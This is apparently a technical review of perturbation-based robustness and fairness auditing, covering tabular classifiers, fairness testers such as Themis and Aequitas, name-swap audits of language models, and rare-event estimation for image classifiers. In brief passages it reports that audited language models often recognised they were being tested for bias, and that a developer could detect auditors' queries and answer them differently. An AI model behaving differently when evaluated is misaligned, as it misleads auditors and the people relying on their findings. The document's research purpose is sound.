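A similar gap appears for any classifier with independent features when δ is small. Let aᵢ be the mean of feature i and Iᵢ its influence, measured on real applicants. The rate is about δ Σ Iᵢ with flips, as before, and about δ Σ (1 − aᵢ²)Iᵢ with redraws, so flips overstate the redraw rate by about δ Σ aᵢ²Iᵢ.

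At larger δ the gap can shrink or change sign. Suppose the software imposes eight independent requirements, each of which 90% of applicants meet, and approves the 43% who meet them all. Flips overstate the redraw rate by 0.092 at δ = 0.05 and by 0.112 at δ = 0.25, but understate it by 0.059 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5 a flipped copy meets all eight requirements with probability 1/256, so the software rejects nearly every copy and the disagreement rate is close to 43%. The redraw rate is 49%, the same as the rate at which two unrelated real applicants get different labels.

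### What each mechanism measures

Flips model careless data entry. If a clerk ticks the wrong box with probability δ, whatever the right answer is, the flip rate is how often such mistakes change a decision. Redraws model other errors, such as when a bank loses a field and fills it in with the value from a randomly chosen applicant. They also show how much decisions vary with a feature as it is distributed in the population.

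The two mechanisms also differ in the share of copies that have a clean history. With redraws, the share is 90% at every δ, a property that *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) notes for skewed features in general. With flips, it falls to 70% at δ = 0.25 and to 50% at δ = 0.5.

Which rate is correct depends on which one the auditor declares as the target, and the right target may be neither. For example, if clerks overlook 2% of clean histories but never invent one, the rate is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the auditor should simulate the clerks' error directly.

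An auditor who has already sampled with flips can still recover the redraw rate by weighting. A redraw removes a clean history with probability 0.2δ and adds a missing one with probability 1.8δ, while a flip does either with probability δ. Counting each removal as 0.2 of a disagreement and each addition as 1.8 gives 0.9δ × 0.2 + 0.1δ × 1.8 = 0.36δ. This weighting requires knowing the 90% figure, and with many features it can have the same variance problem as reweighting from a small flip probability to a large one.

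### The Fourier formula on skewed data

The Fourier formula for the disagreement rate assumed balanced features. To adapt it, replace each feature x by

φ(x) = (x − a)/√(1 − a²),

which has mean 0 and mean square 1 in the real population. *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (2024) and *Noise Sensitivity in Continuum Percolation* (2011) both use expansions of this kind. For the repayment history, φ is 1/3 if the history is clean and −3 if it isn't, and the classifier becomes

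h(x) = 0.8 + 0.6φ(x).

The squared coefficients, 0.64 and 0.36, still sum to 1.

The perturbation keeps φ(x) with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a fresh value whose average is zero, so the average of φ(x)φ(y) is ρ. For a set S of independent features, the product of their φ values contributes to the average only if no feature in S is redrawn, which has probability ρ^|S|. The noise stability is therefore Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)², the same formula as before with the new coefficients. In the example it is 0.64 + 0.36ρ, so the disagreement rate is 0.36δ.

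With flips the formula fails. Flips lower the share of clean histories among the copies, so φ(y) no longer averages zero. Its average is −2δa/√(1 − a²), or −(8/3)δ here. Multiplying out h(x)h(y) then leaves a cross term between the constant and the feature:

0.8 × 0.6 × (−8/3)δ = −1.28δ.

With this term, the noise stability is 0.64 + 0.36(1 − 2δ) − 1.28δ = 1 − 2δ, which gives the correct disagreement rate, δ. Without it, the formula gives the redraw rate, which is too low by 0.64δ, half of the missing 1.28δ.

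Ajarra and colleagues define robustness by flips but compute it using coefficients fitted to the data and the factor ρ^|S|. Their proof sets the cross terms to zero, which is correct for balanced, independent features but not for skewed ones. This mismatch between definition and computation may affect the errors they report for recidivism data.

Redrawing features instead of flipping them doesn't make the formula correct if the features depend on each other. Suppose two balanced fields always agree in real records, and the software rejects any record where they differ. It approves every real applicant, so the fitted expansion is the constant 1 and the formula gives a disagreement rate of zero. But independently flipping or redrawing the fields makes them differ with probability 2δ(1 − δ), so the software rejects 9.5% of copies at δ = 0.05. The formula misses these rejections because its coefficients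 are fitted to real records, which contain no information about how the software treats records that never occur.

### Impossible records

Independent changes often produce such records. Programmers usually store a categorical feature, such as employment status, as a one-hot code, which has one column per category and sets exactly one column to 1 and the rest to 0. A valid change of category therefore alters exactly two columns. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a code as invalid if several columns are 1, if none is, or if any column holds a value other than 0 or 1.

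With five categories and independent flips, the code stays valid only if nothing flips, or if the active column and one other flip. That has probability

(1 − δ)⁵ + 4δ²(1 − δ)³.

With one five-category field, 22% of copies are invalid at δ = 0.05, 66% at δ = 0.25 and 84% at δ = 0.5. With three such fields, the shares are 52%, 96% and over 99%. The figures for small δ understate the problem, because most of the valid copies are unchanged and can't produce a disagreement. At δ = 0.05, 96% of the copies in which a five-category field changed describe an applicant who cannot exist.

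Numerical features have the same problem when they are strongly correlated. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added independent noise to two features with a correlation of 0.95 and counted a copy as unusual if it fell in a region as sparse as the one holding the rarest 10% of real records. The share of unusual copies was 10.6% with noise of 0.25 standard deviations, 38.3% with 0.5 and 66.8% with 1. Noise with the same correlation as the data reduced these shares to 0%, 1.2% and 17.7%.

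In census records with five numerical fields, Burger found that about 73% of noisy copies broke a physical constraint, whether or not the noise matched the data's correlations. Most had a negative capital gain or loss. The size of the noise hardly matters for this kind of error. Most people have zero in both fields, and symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so independent noise makes at least one negative three times in four, even at a tiny radius.

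A classifier still returns a label for an impossible record, but nothing in its training data determined what that label should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this behaviour extrapolation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how extreme it can get in models that predict house prices. A linear model with interaction terms gave a sensible prediction of 6.0 for a house priced at 8.8, in a dataset where the average is 22.5. When a standard explanation method mixed in feature values from other houses, some predictions fell to around −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. If a classifier turned such a score into "approve" or "reject", the auditor would see an ordinary label and no sign that anything was wrong.

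Silva and colleagues tested a tree-based classifier that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJumpAttack, a black-box search for label changes, succeeded on 81.8% of 1,000 records when its output was unrestricted, which allowed values above 200,000 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. When the researchers repaired each result into a valid record, the success rate was 42.9%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the repair reversed some label changes, since they applied it only after the search had finished. A method designed for tabular data changed 89.2% of the predictions using valid records. These methods search for failures instead of perturbing inputs at random, so the percentages don't carry over to a disagreement rate, but they show that measured robustness can depend heavily on which records are allowed.

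In fairness tests, impossible records can cause both false alarms and missed discrimination. In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) examined tests that change only a person's sex, which can create impossible records such as a female husband. They checked 100 cases by hand, adjusting related fields where necessary. The sex-only test flagged 20.4% of the cases that were harmless after adjustment and missed 27.5% of those that were discriminatory. In one false alarm, changing a male cleaner's sex to female lost him a favourable prediction, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it.

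Impossible records also make an audit easy to detect. *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) studies detectors that separate synthetic rows from real ones, and a dishonest developer could use such a detector to recognize an auditor's queries and answer them differently.

### Keeping copies realistic

The simplest remedy is to perturb a category as a unit, by redrawing the whole field instead of flipping its columns. This removes invalid codes but not impossible combinations of fields, for which the auditor needs rules. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses rules of thumb, such as that a married woman cannot be a "husband". Computing time is rarely an obstacle. In the intrusion test, the search took 196 seconds with repairs and 193 without. The expert work needed to write the rules is a bigger obstacle. Of the 53 studies reviewed in *Insights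 on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 14 used constraints written by hand from domain knowledge. According to the review, incomplete rules let invalid records through, while badly specified ones can exclude too much.

An auditor with a set of rules could discard invalid copies and draw again. Discarding a copy before submitting it uses no queries, but it changes the perturbation. With a five-category field and flips at δ = 0.05, 98.9% of the surviving copies have the original category. The auditor would then report a low disagreement rate mainly because the field almost never changed.

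Another option is to take copies from real data. Burger drew complete records from the 150 nearest neighbours of each person, and none broke a physical constraint. The auditor needs a large dataset for this, and someone with an unusual record may have no close neighbours, so the perturbation radius varies from person to person.

A more flexible method redraws a feature from its conditional distribution, meaning the values it takes among people whose other features are similar. Conditional and independent redraws can give different answers even when the model is perfectly accurate. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features, two of which have a correlation of 0.9. Redrawing one of these two independently produces a mean squared change in the outcome of 0.167, compared with only 0.033 when it is redrawn conditionally, because the other feature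 largely determines its value.

The auditor has to estimate the conditional distribution, and that takes another model. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use this procedure:

1. Shuffle each column of the dataset separately to make fake records.
2. Train a random forest to tell real records from fake ones.
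3. Generate better fakes from the groups of similar records that the forest has found, and train again.
4. Stop when the forest can do no better than chance, and draw new feature values from its final groups.

Small groups preserve the relationships between features but leave little variation, so a redrawn value may barely differ from the old one. Large groups give more variation but allow unrealistic combinations. The group size therefore partly determines the perturbation radius, which an auditor may not notice. The method handles mixed data types but adds computing time and memory use, according to *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that includes it. Borgonovo and colleagues instead propose rescaling every feature to a normal distribution, then shuffling the part that the other features can't predict. The new records are guaranteed to follow the real distribution only if the rescaled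 features are jointly normal.

Generative models don't reliably satisfy known constraints either. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) found that more than half of the generated records broke them in 13 of 25 scenarios, and that every record did in five. They add a layer that eliminates violations by moving each invalid record to a nearby valid one, but users still have to write the constraints.

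Conditional redraws can also hide discrimination from a fairness audit. If a file lists someone as a husband, redrawing their sex given the other fields will almost always return "male", so the test will find no discrimination no matter how the software treats women. The auditor has to decide which fields should change together, here sex and relationship, and which should stay fixed.

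## Testing decision software for individual discrimination

Software engineers use random perturbation to look for what they call discriminatory records. A record is discriminatory if changing only its protected fields, such as race or sex, changes the decision. Themis and Aequitas are two early black-box tools for this. Themis estimates how common discriminatory records are, while Aequitas searches for as many as it can.

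### Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis. The user supplies the software, the protected fields and a schema that lists the permitted values of every field. Themis then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a record uniformly at random from the schema.
2. Query the software on that record.
3. Query it on copies with other values in the protected fields, until one gets a different decision or no values are left.
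4. Count the record as discriminatory if any copy got a different decision.

The Themis score is the share of records for which at least one change to the protected fields would change the decision. For one protected field with two values, it equals the share of decisions that change when the auditor switches that field in every record. With more values, it is usually higher than the share that change when the new value is picked at random. If only one of four other races would change a decision, Themis counts the record in full, while a random switch to one of the four would change the decision a quarter of the time.

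After a minimum number of records, Themis stops as soon as

z√(p(1 − p)/r) < ε,

where r is the number of records so far, p is the share counted, ε is the margin of error the user accepts and z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence (2.576 for 99%). With ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, this takes 664 records if p is one half and about 260 if it is 11%. The rule relies on the normal approximation, so it is unreliable for rare discrimination. With a minimum of 100 records and a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that no decision changes, which makes the computed margin zero and ends the test.

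Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on US census data or German credit data. The developers of 12 versions had tried to prevent discrimination by race or gender. One of these, a decision tree meant to be fair to both genders, approved men and women at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing the gender field altered 11.27% of decisions. These figures imply that about 5.9% of records would be approved only as one gender and about 5.4% only as the other. Changing only race altered 38.40% of the same tree's decisions.

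Scores rise quickly when several fields may change together. One standard classifier scored 0.05% for race alone and 98.1% for race and country of birth together. Themis tries every combination of values and counts a record if at least one changes the decision, so the 98.1% doesn't mean that a typical change of country would alter it. Adding a protected field can never lower the score, because every earlier combination is still available. When Themis looks for all sets of fields that score above a threshold, it can therefore skip every larger set that contains one that has already passed. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average.

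Several of the measured gaps in approval rates exceed the corresponding score, although a true gap cannot exceed the true score. For example, one gap is 8.90 points, while its score is 7.20%. The likely cause is sampling error, since Themis estimates the two numbers from different random records.

The scores are shares of the records that the schema allows, although the paper describes them as shares of individuals. A combination of age, job and marital status that nobody has counts as much as a common one. Themis can also run on a set of records that represents the software's real users, to measure what the paper calls apparent discrimination, but the experiments didn't evaluate that mode.

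### Aequitas

Themis draws records uniformly, so it finds few cases when discrimination is rare. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) designed Aequitas to find cases faster. Aequitas also starts by drawing records uniformly, but it then takes a long series of small steps from each discriminatory record it found. At each step, it raises or lowers one non-protected field by 1, tries all values of the protected fields on the new record, and continues from there. This works if discriminatory records lie close together, which Udeshi and colleagues expect because most small changes don't alter a model's output.

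Aequitas has three versions. The simplest picks at random which field to change and in which direction. The semi-directed version learns which direction of change in each field tends to produce more cases of discrimination, and the fully directed version also learns which fields to change.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers that predict income from census data, with gender as the protected field. The fully directed version found on average 9.6 times as many discriminatory inputs per generated input as random sampling, and at best 20.4 times as many. For one classifier, it found 10,000 discriminatory inputs in 228 seconds, while random sampling took 1,590 seconds. The researchers then retrained the classifiers with some of these inputs added to the training data, which reduced the estimated share of discriminatory inputs by 43.2% on average.

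### Finding cases and counting them

The share of discriminatory inputs among those that a guided search generates is not an estimate of how common they are. Udeshi and colleagues estimated that separately, from uniform draws, and the two sets of figures are very different:

| Classifier | Estimate from uniform draws | Share in the fully directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed for fairness | 3.86% | 70.32% |
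| Standard support vector machine | 0.33% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 34.98% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 6.65% |
| Combined forest and tree | 7.73% | 37.9% |

The classifier designed for fairness is twice as bad as the random forest when measured by the search, but the random forest is more than twice as bad when measured by uniform draws. The search result depends heavily on how tightly the discriminatory cases cluster. Suppose two classifiers each discriminate on 2% of records. If the first classifier's cases are all in one block, almost every record checked by a local search that starts inside the block will be discriminatory, but if the second classifier's cases are scattered at random, the same search will find discrimination in only about 2% of the records it checks.

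Even the number of cases is hard to interpret. The paper gives the input domain as 10⁶ records, and 3.86% of that is 38,600. But 70.32% of the 357,375 inputs generated for that classifier is about 251,000. Either the domain is much larger than stated or the count includes many repeats.

To turn search results into an estimate, an auditor would have to weight them:

estimate = (1/m) Σ wᵢZᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ).

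Here Zᵢ is 1 if record xᵢ is discriminatory and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the record's probability in the population under audit, and qᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that the search would pick it at step i, given everything found before. The weighted average has the right expected value only if every record in the population has some chance of selection at each step. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) states this condition for importance sampling in general. Aequitas's local steps violate this condition because, with 12 non-protected fields, a step can reach at most 24 records, and all others have zero probability of selection.

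The auditor could fix this by tossing a coin before each step and drawing from the whole population if it lands heads. No weight then exceeds 2, and the estimate is unbiased. But the estimate is no more precise than if the auditor had discarded every local step, because 24 neighbours contain almost none of the population's discriminatory records.

A search helps more if it suggests a large region to sample. Suppose it points to a group that makes up 5% of applicants, in which 60% of records are discriminatory, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The overall rate is 3.475%. If the auditor draws 500 records from the group and 500 from the other applicants, and weights the two rates by 0.05 and 0.95, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points. Uniform sampling would need about 3,300 records for the same standard error. The auditor must fix the group's boundaries before drawing the new sample and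 must know its share of the population. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) suggests a similar use of importance sampling, in which an approximate model of the population guides the draws.

Most later testers have followed Aequitas in using guided search. According to a survey, *Fairness Testing* (2022), researchers turned to it because random generation found too few cases of discrimination. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the goal as finding as many unique cases as possible, in input spaces of up to 4 × 10¹⁵ records. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) treats a single case as enough to call a network unfair. Such methods suit a developer who needs examples to fix, or anyone who wants to disprove a claim of perfect fairness. They don't show a regulator how many people the problem affects.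 *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that case-finding methods typically report that violations exist without statistically quantifying disparities between groups. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) still uses a version of Themis to find cases in neural networks.

### When other features may also move

Both tools compare people who are identical except in protected fields. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, also covers people who are similar, so an auditor may want to let other features differ slightly. The number of comparisons grows quickly as more fields are allowed to change. If records have a race field and 19 other yes-or-no fields, and only race changes, each record has one counterpart. If up to l other fields may change as well, it has 20 counterparts for l = 1, 191 for l = 2 and 1,160 for l = 3.

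A wider radius also produces disagreements that have nothing to do with race. Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the software approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. Changing an applicant's race never changes the decision. But if the copy's income also differs by a random amount of up to r in either direction, the disagreement rate is 1% at r = $2,000 and 5% at r = $10,000. At r = $10,000, the software fails the worst-case standard for 20% of applicants, because at least one similar person would get a different decision.

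*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) points out that such counterexamples are inevitable whenever a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature. The paper uses a definition that sets a tolerance for each non-protected feature and ignores records on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Its method calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of the remaining records that have a counterexample. The method needs the structure of the decision trees, so a black-box auditor can't use it.

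The confidence threshold removes false alarms near the boundary, but it can also remove real cases of discrimination. Suppose the software requires an income of $50,000 from white applicants and $52,000 from Black applicants. The decision depends on race only for people who earn between those amounts. They are all close to a boundary, so the model may have low confidence about every one of them.

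Random changes in income can hide the same discrimination. Changing race alone alters 2% of decisions, so testing 150 pairs gives a 95% chance of revealing it. When income also changes randomly by up to $10,000, 5.2% of decisions change, compared with 5.0% when only income changes. An auditor would need nearly 100,000 pairs in each of two separate runs for that difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing two copies of a record that have the same new income but different races works much better, because their decisions differ 2% of the time.

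As the radius grows, the result depends more on which inputs the auditor considers similar. If the test can change a field that records a past bankruptcy, a different decision may be justified. In some settings, even a change in identity alone can be relevant. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared pairs of medical questions that differed in the patient's identity and judged that 91% of the answers should have been the same. For the rest, a different answer isn't by itself evidence of bias.

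### A confidence statement

An auditor who draws pairs at random can already report a binomial interval for the disagreement rate. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, provide confidence intervals for a different quantity, which is how much worse a model performs on similar people whom a search has chosen to expose its weaknesses. Their measure of similarity ignores differences associated with race and gender. The test works as follows:

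1. Take a person whose true outcome is known, and compute the model's loss, a numerical penalty for predicting that outcome badly.
2. Move the person's record in small steps that increase the loss, with a penalty for moving to someone dissimilar.
3. After a fixed number of steps, divide the new loss by the original loss.
4. Repeat for n people, and compute the mean S and standard deviation V of the ratios.
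5. Reject the claim that the model is fair if S − 1.645V/√n exceeds 1.25.

The left side of that comparison is a lower confidence limit, so if a model's true mean ratio is at most 1.25, the test wrongly rejects it no more than 5% of the time for large n. The 1.25 threshold adapts the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

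On census data, the lower limit averaged 3.68 for an ordinary neural network and 1.02 for one trained to be individually fair. The test rejected the ordinary network in all ten repetitions and the individually fair one in none. A model trained to equalize outcomes between groups did worse than the ordinary network, at 5.71. None of the models received race or gender as an input, so a test that changes only those fields would have found nothing. Maity and colleagues detected the problem by varying other features in directions that predict race or gender.

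Their test requires the model's gradients, so it is a tool for developers and internal auditors. It limits how often a fair model is wrongly flagged, however few steps the search takes, but a short search can miss a very unfair model. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. In a simulation with one protected and one legitimate feature, rotating the measure by 5° or 10° made the test reject some models because they relied heavily on the legitimate feature.

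### Names and groups in prompts

Auditors now apply the same idea to language models by changing a name or a stated group in a prompt. This design comes from field experiments on hiring. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces it to a 2004 study in which otherwise equivalent fictitious résumés got substantially different callback rates depending on whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant.

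A language model's output can vary randomly between runs on the same input, a difficulty that didn't arise with Themis. If a model approves a file 90% of the time, two runs on that file give different decisions 18% of the time. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore scores each unchanged CV several times and uses the variation as a baseline for the effect of adding a demographic signal.

Repeated runs aren't a sufficient baseline, because models also react to changes in wording that have no bearing on the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. It changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. The size of the edit also matters. On one question about treatment, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text replaced by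 paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. The share of text changed acts as a perturbation radius, so a fair comparison needs paraphrases that change as much text as the gender swap does.

With that baseline, Yang and colleagues reanalysed a study which had reported that medical advice was sensitive to gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, all for more colourful language and none for gender. Comparing against repeated runs would have been misleading, because 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's own randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

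These null results do not rule out real effects. The reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions. If the two rates in the larger experiment came from independent samples, the 95% interval for their difference would be about −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points, so a moderate effect of gender is still possible. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect.

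There is also disagreement about what an auditor should measure. For a patient whose treatment changes with the gender field, it matters little that a paraphrase might have changed it too. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) argues that names can alter individual hiring scores without consistently favouring any group, and that this arbitrariness is harmful in itself. The full disagreement rate, 14.9% in the medical example, is the right measure of that harm, but the 0.8 points by which it exceeds the rate for paraphrases better show whether the model responds to gender in particular.

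Counting changed answers can also miss a consistent bias. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so certain that the shift rarely changed its answer, and the rate of changed answers was only 0.7 points above the paraphrase baseline. Detecting the shift required the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

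Results also depend on how the prompt signals identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled it through names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They measured how each cue shifted the answers to each question. The shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of cue was the same, but only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable. The result of an audit that uses only names may therefore not carry over to dialect.

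This may explain some of the conflicting findings reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which include hiring audits that found a preference for white applicants and one large audit that found no significant effects. In the large audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants' shortlisting rates was −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to +0.2).

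To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added some to the triage rankings. The method estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. Their comparisons also concern group averages, so the result doesn't show that the disagreement rate is low.

The models often recognized the test. When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, they tied them every time. When asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran made the test harder to recognize by giving the four applicants files of different quality and rotating the names among the files across many requests. This reduced the rate to 2%.

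## Image classifiers at small radii

Changing a name in a prompt or a race field in a record alters some decisions often enough for an auditor to count them, but slight changes to an image's pixels may not. If an image is far from the classifier's decision boundary, the chance that random noise changes its label can be one in a million or far lower. Almost every run of practical size of the uniform perturbation estimator then returns zero, which has a tiny absolute error but a relative error of 100%.

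### Noise on 784 pixels

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each image as 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Take a linear classifier on such images. It computes a score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b,

and the label depends only on whether the score is positive. Suppose that every weight has the same size w, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and that the image has a positive score. Noise then moves each pixel independently by a random amount, uniform between −r and r.

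An attacker with the same limit would move every pixel by r in the direction that lowers the score, which lowers it by 784wr in total. The smallest radius at which any change flips the label is therefore

r* = f(x)/(784w).

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the general version, in which r* is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

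Random noise achieves much less because the pixels push in both directions. A uniform amount between −r and r has mean zero and variance r²/3. The 784 contributions are independent, so their variances add up to 784w²r²/3, and the standard deviation of the total is wr√(784/3). The label flips if the noise lowers the score by more than f(x), which equals 784wr*. Measured in standard deviations, that distance is

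784wr* / (wr√(784/3)) = √(3 × 784) × r*/r ≈ 48.5 × r*/r.

For d pixels the factor is √(3d). The √d arises because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to d and the typical random effect only in proportion to √d. The √3 comes from the variance of uniform noise. A sum of 784 such terms is close to normal, so the share of noisy copies with a different label is roughly the tail of the normal curve beyond that distance:

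| Radius r | Distance in standard deviations | Disagreement rate for this image | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5r* | 9.7 | about 1 in 10²² | about 10²⁴ |
| 10r* | 4.85 | 6 in 10 million | 160 million |
| 15r* | 3.23 | 0.06% | 160,000 |
| 20r* | 2.42 | 0.8% | 13,000 |
| 50r* | 0.97 | 17% | 500 |

Doubling the radius from 10r* to 20r* multiplies the rate by about 12,000, whereas doubling the flip probability δ for balanced binary features at most doubles it. For this image, the label can change at 10r* only if noise in at least 79 pixels shifts the classifier's score in the same direction, which rarely happens.

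The rate depends on the distribution of the noise as well as its radius. If every pixel moves by exactly r, up or down at random, the variance is r², compared with r²/3 for uniform noise, and the rate at 10r* is 0.26%, about 4,000 times higher. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes a conservative estimate for when the noise distribution is unknown.

Equal weights are a favourable case. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the √d advantage disappears if a classifier uses only one pixel. Noise of radius 10r* would then flip the label 45% of the time. Trained classifiers fall in between. They trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and looked for the radius at which 1.5% of noisy copies change label. By their fitted formula, this radius is about 11r*, compared with 22r* for equal weights.

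The same formula, with the constant fitted on MNIST, predicted the results for VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs. The argument applies even though a deep network is far from linear, because it only assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi had already derived bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary curves. In practice, most photographs therefore keep their label when stored with only 3 bits per colour value, even though the rounding visibly damages them.

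### What a run without flips shows

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 noisy copies of one image and every copy keeps the label. The exact binomial interval then puts the image's disagreement rate at that radius below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The auditor would probably get the same result at 10r*, at 5r* and at any radius below r*, where no flip exists. At 10r*, 99.4% of such runs contain no flip, and the auditor would need about 4.9 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. So if two networks both produce no flips, the auditor can't use that result to determine which is safer. The result also doesn't carry over to larger radii, since 10,000 draws at 20r* would contain about 77 flips.

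Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, certify a flip rate of at most 0.1%, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, if about 25,000 random draws produce no flips. (The exact binomial calculation requires only about 11,500.) They then search for the largest radius that passes this test. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units, that radius averaged 0.35, compared with a worst-case radius of 0.027. For a network with four layers of 1,024 units, the figures were 0.57 and 0.0096.

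These gaps are probably overestimates. Each test checked whether noise could raise one randomly chosen wrong digit above the right one, and a test against all nine wrong digits would fail at smaller radii. The worst-case figures also come from a certification algorithm, which can understate the true radius, especially in deep networks. Still, a factor of 13 for the small network is in line with the calculation for linear classifiers.

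An upper limit of 0.03% is good enough for many purposes, but not for a system that runs all day. A camera that classifies 30 frames a second, with a 6 in 10 million chance of error on each, would make an error about every 15 hours. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that limits the most serious failures to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Showing by plain sampling that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per image would take three billion draws without a flip.

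The average disagreement rate over many images is much easier to estimate than the rate for a single image. Suppose r* is spread evenly across images from 0 to some maximum, and the noise radius is ten times the median r*. The median image then has a disagreement rate of 6 in 10 million, but the average over all images is about 4%, and the fifth of the images nearest the boundary account for more than 97% of it. Wang and colleagues found that a few fragile inputs also dominate the average in trained networks, and they conclude that the rare-event problem largely disappears when estimating it. Large relative errors on the robust images barely affect the average. Special methods are needed when the auditor wants the rate for one particular image, or when even the most fragile images hardly ever change label.

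### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multi-level splitting, a method physicists had used since the 1950s to study how particles pass through barriers. It estimates a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones, using a score that measures how close a noisy copy is to changing the label. The score is the network's highest output for any other label minus its output for the original label, so it is negative while the label holds and reaches zero when the label changes.

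1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the copies reach.
3. Discard the other copies, and duplicate survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps. If a step would leave the permitted ball or take the score below the level, the copy stays where it is.
5. Set a new level from the new scores and repeat until the level reaches zero.
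6. Multiply together the fractions of copies that reached each level.

For the linear classifier at 10r*, a typical run would set its levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations, with a tenth of the copies reaching each new level. The boundary is at 4.85, and 62% of the copies that reach the sixth level also cross it. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.62, or about 6 in 10 million, although no step involves an event rarer than one in ten.

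If an image has no flips within the radius, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it once the running product falls below a chosen threshold, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, and report zero. A reported zero therefore means that the estimated probability of a flip was below the threshold. That estimate can be wrong if the search missed flips, but any flip it finds is real.

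They tested splitting on a small network that uses six numbers to predict whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 safety properties, and exact verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported none for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest violations. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, and splitting took about three seconds. These times somewhat overstate splitting's speed advantage, because plain sampling used 10 billion draws even for common violations, which a few thousand draws would have measured well.

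Step 4 accounts for most of the queries in splitting, since nearly every trial step takes one. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps. At 10r* these settings take up to 60 million queries, and if the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 7% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 300 million queries for the same precision, five times as many. At 5r* splitting needs about 220 million queries and plain sampling more than 10²³. But at 20r* plain sampling needs only about 70,000, while splitting with these settings uses 20 million.

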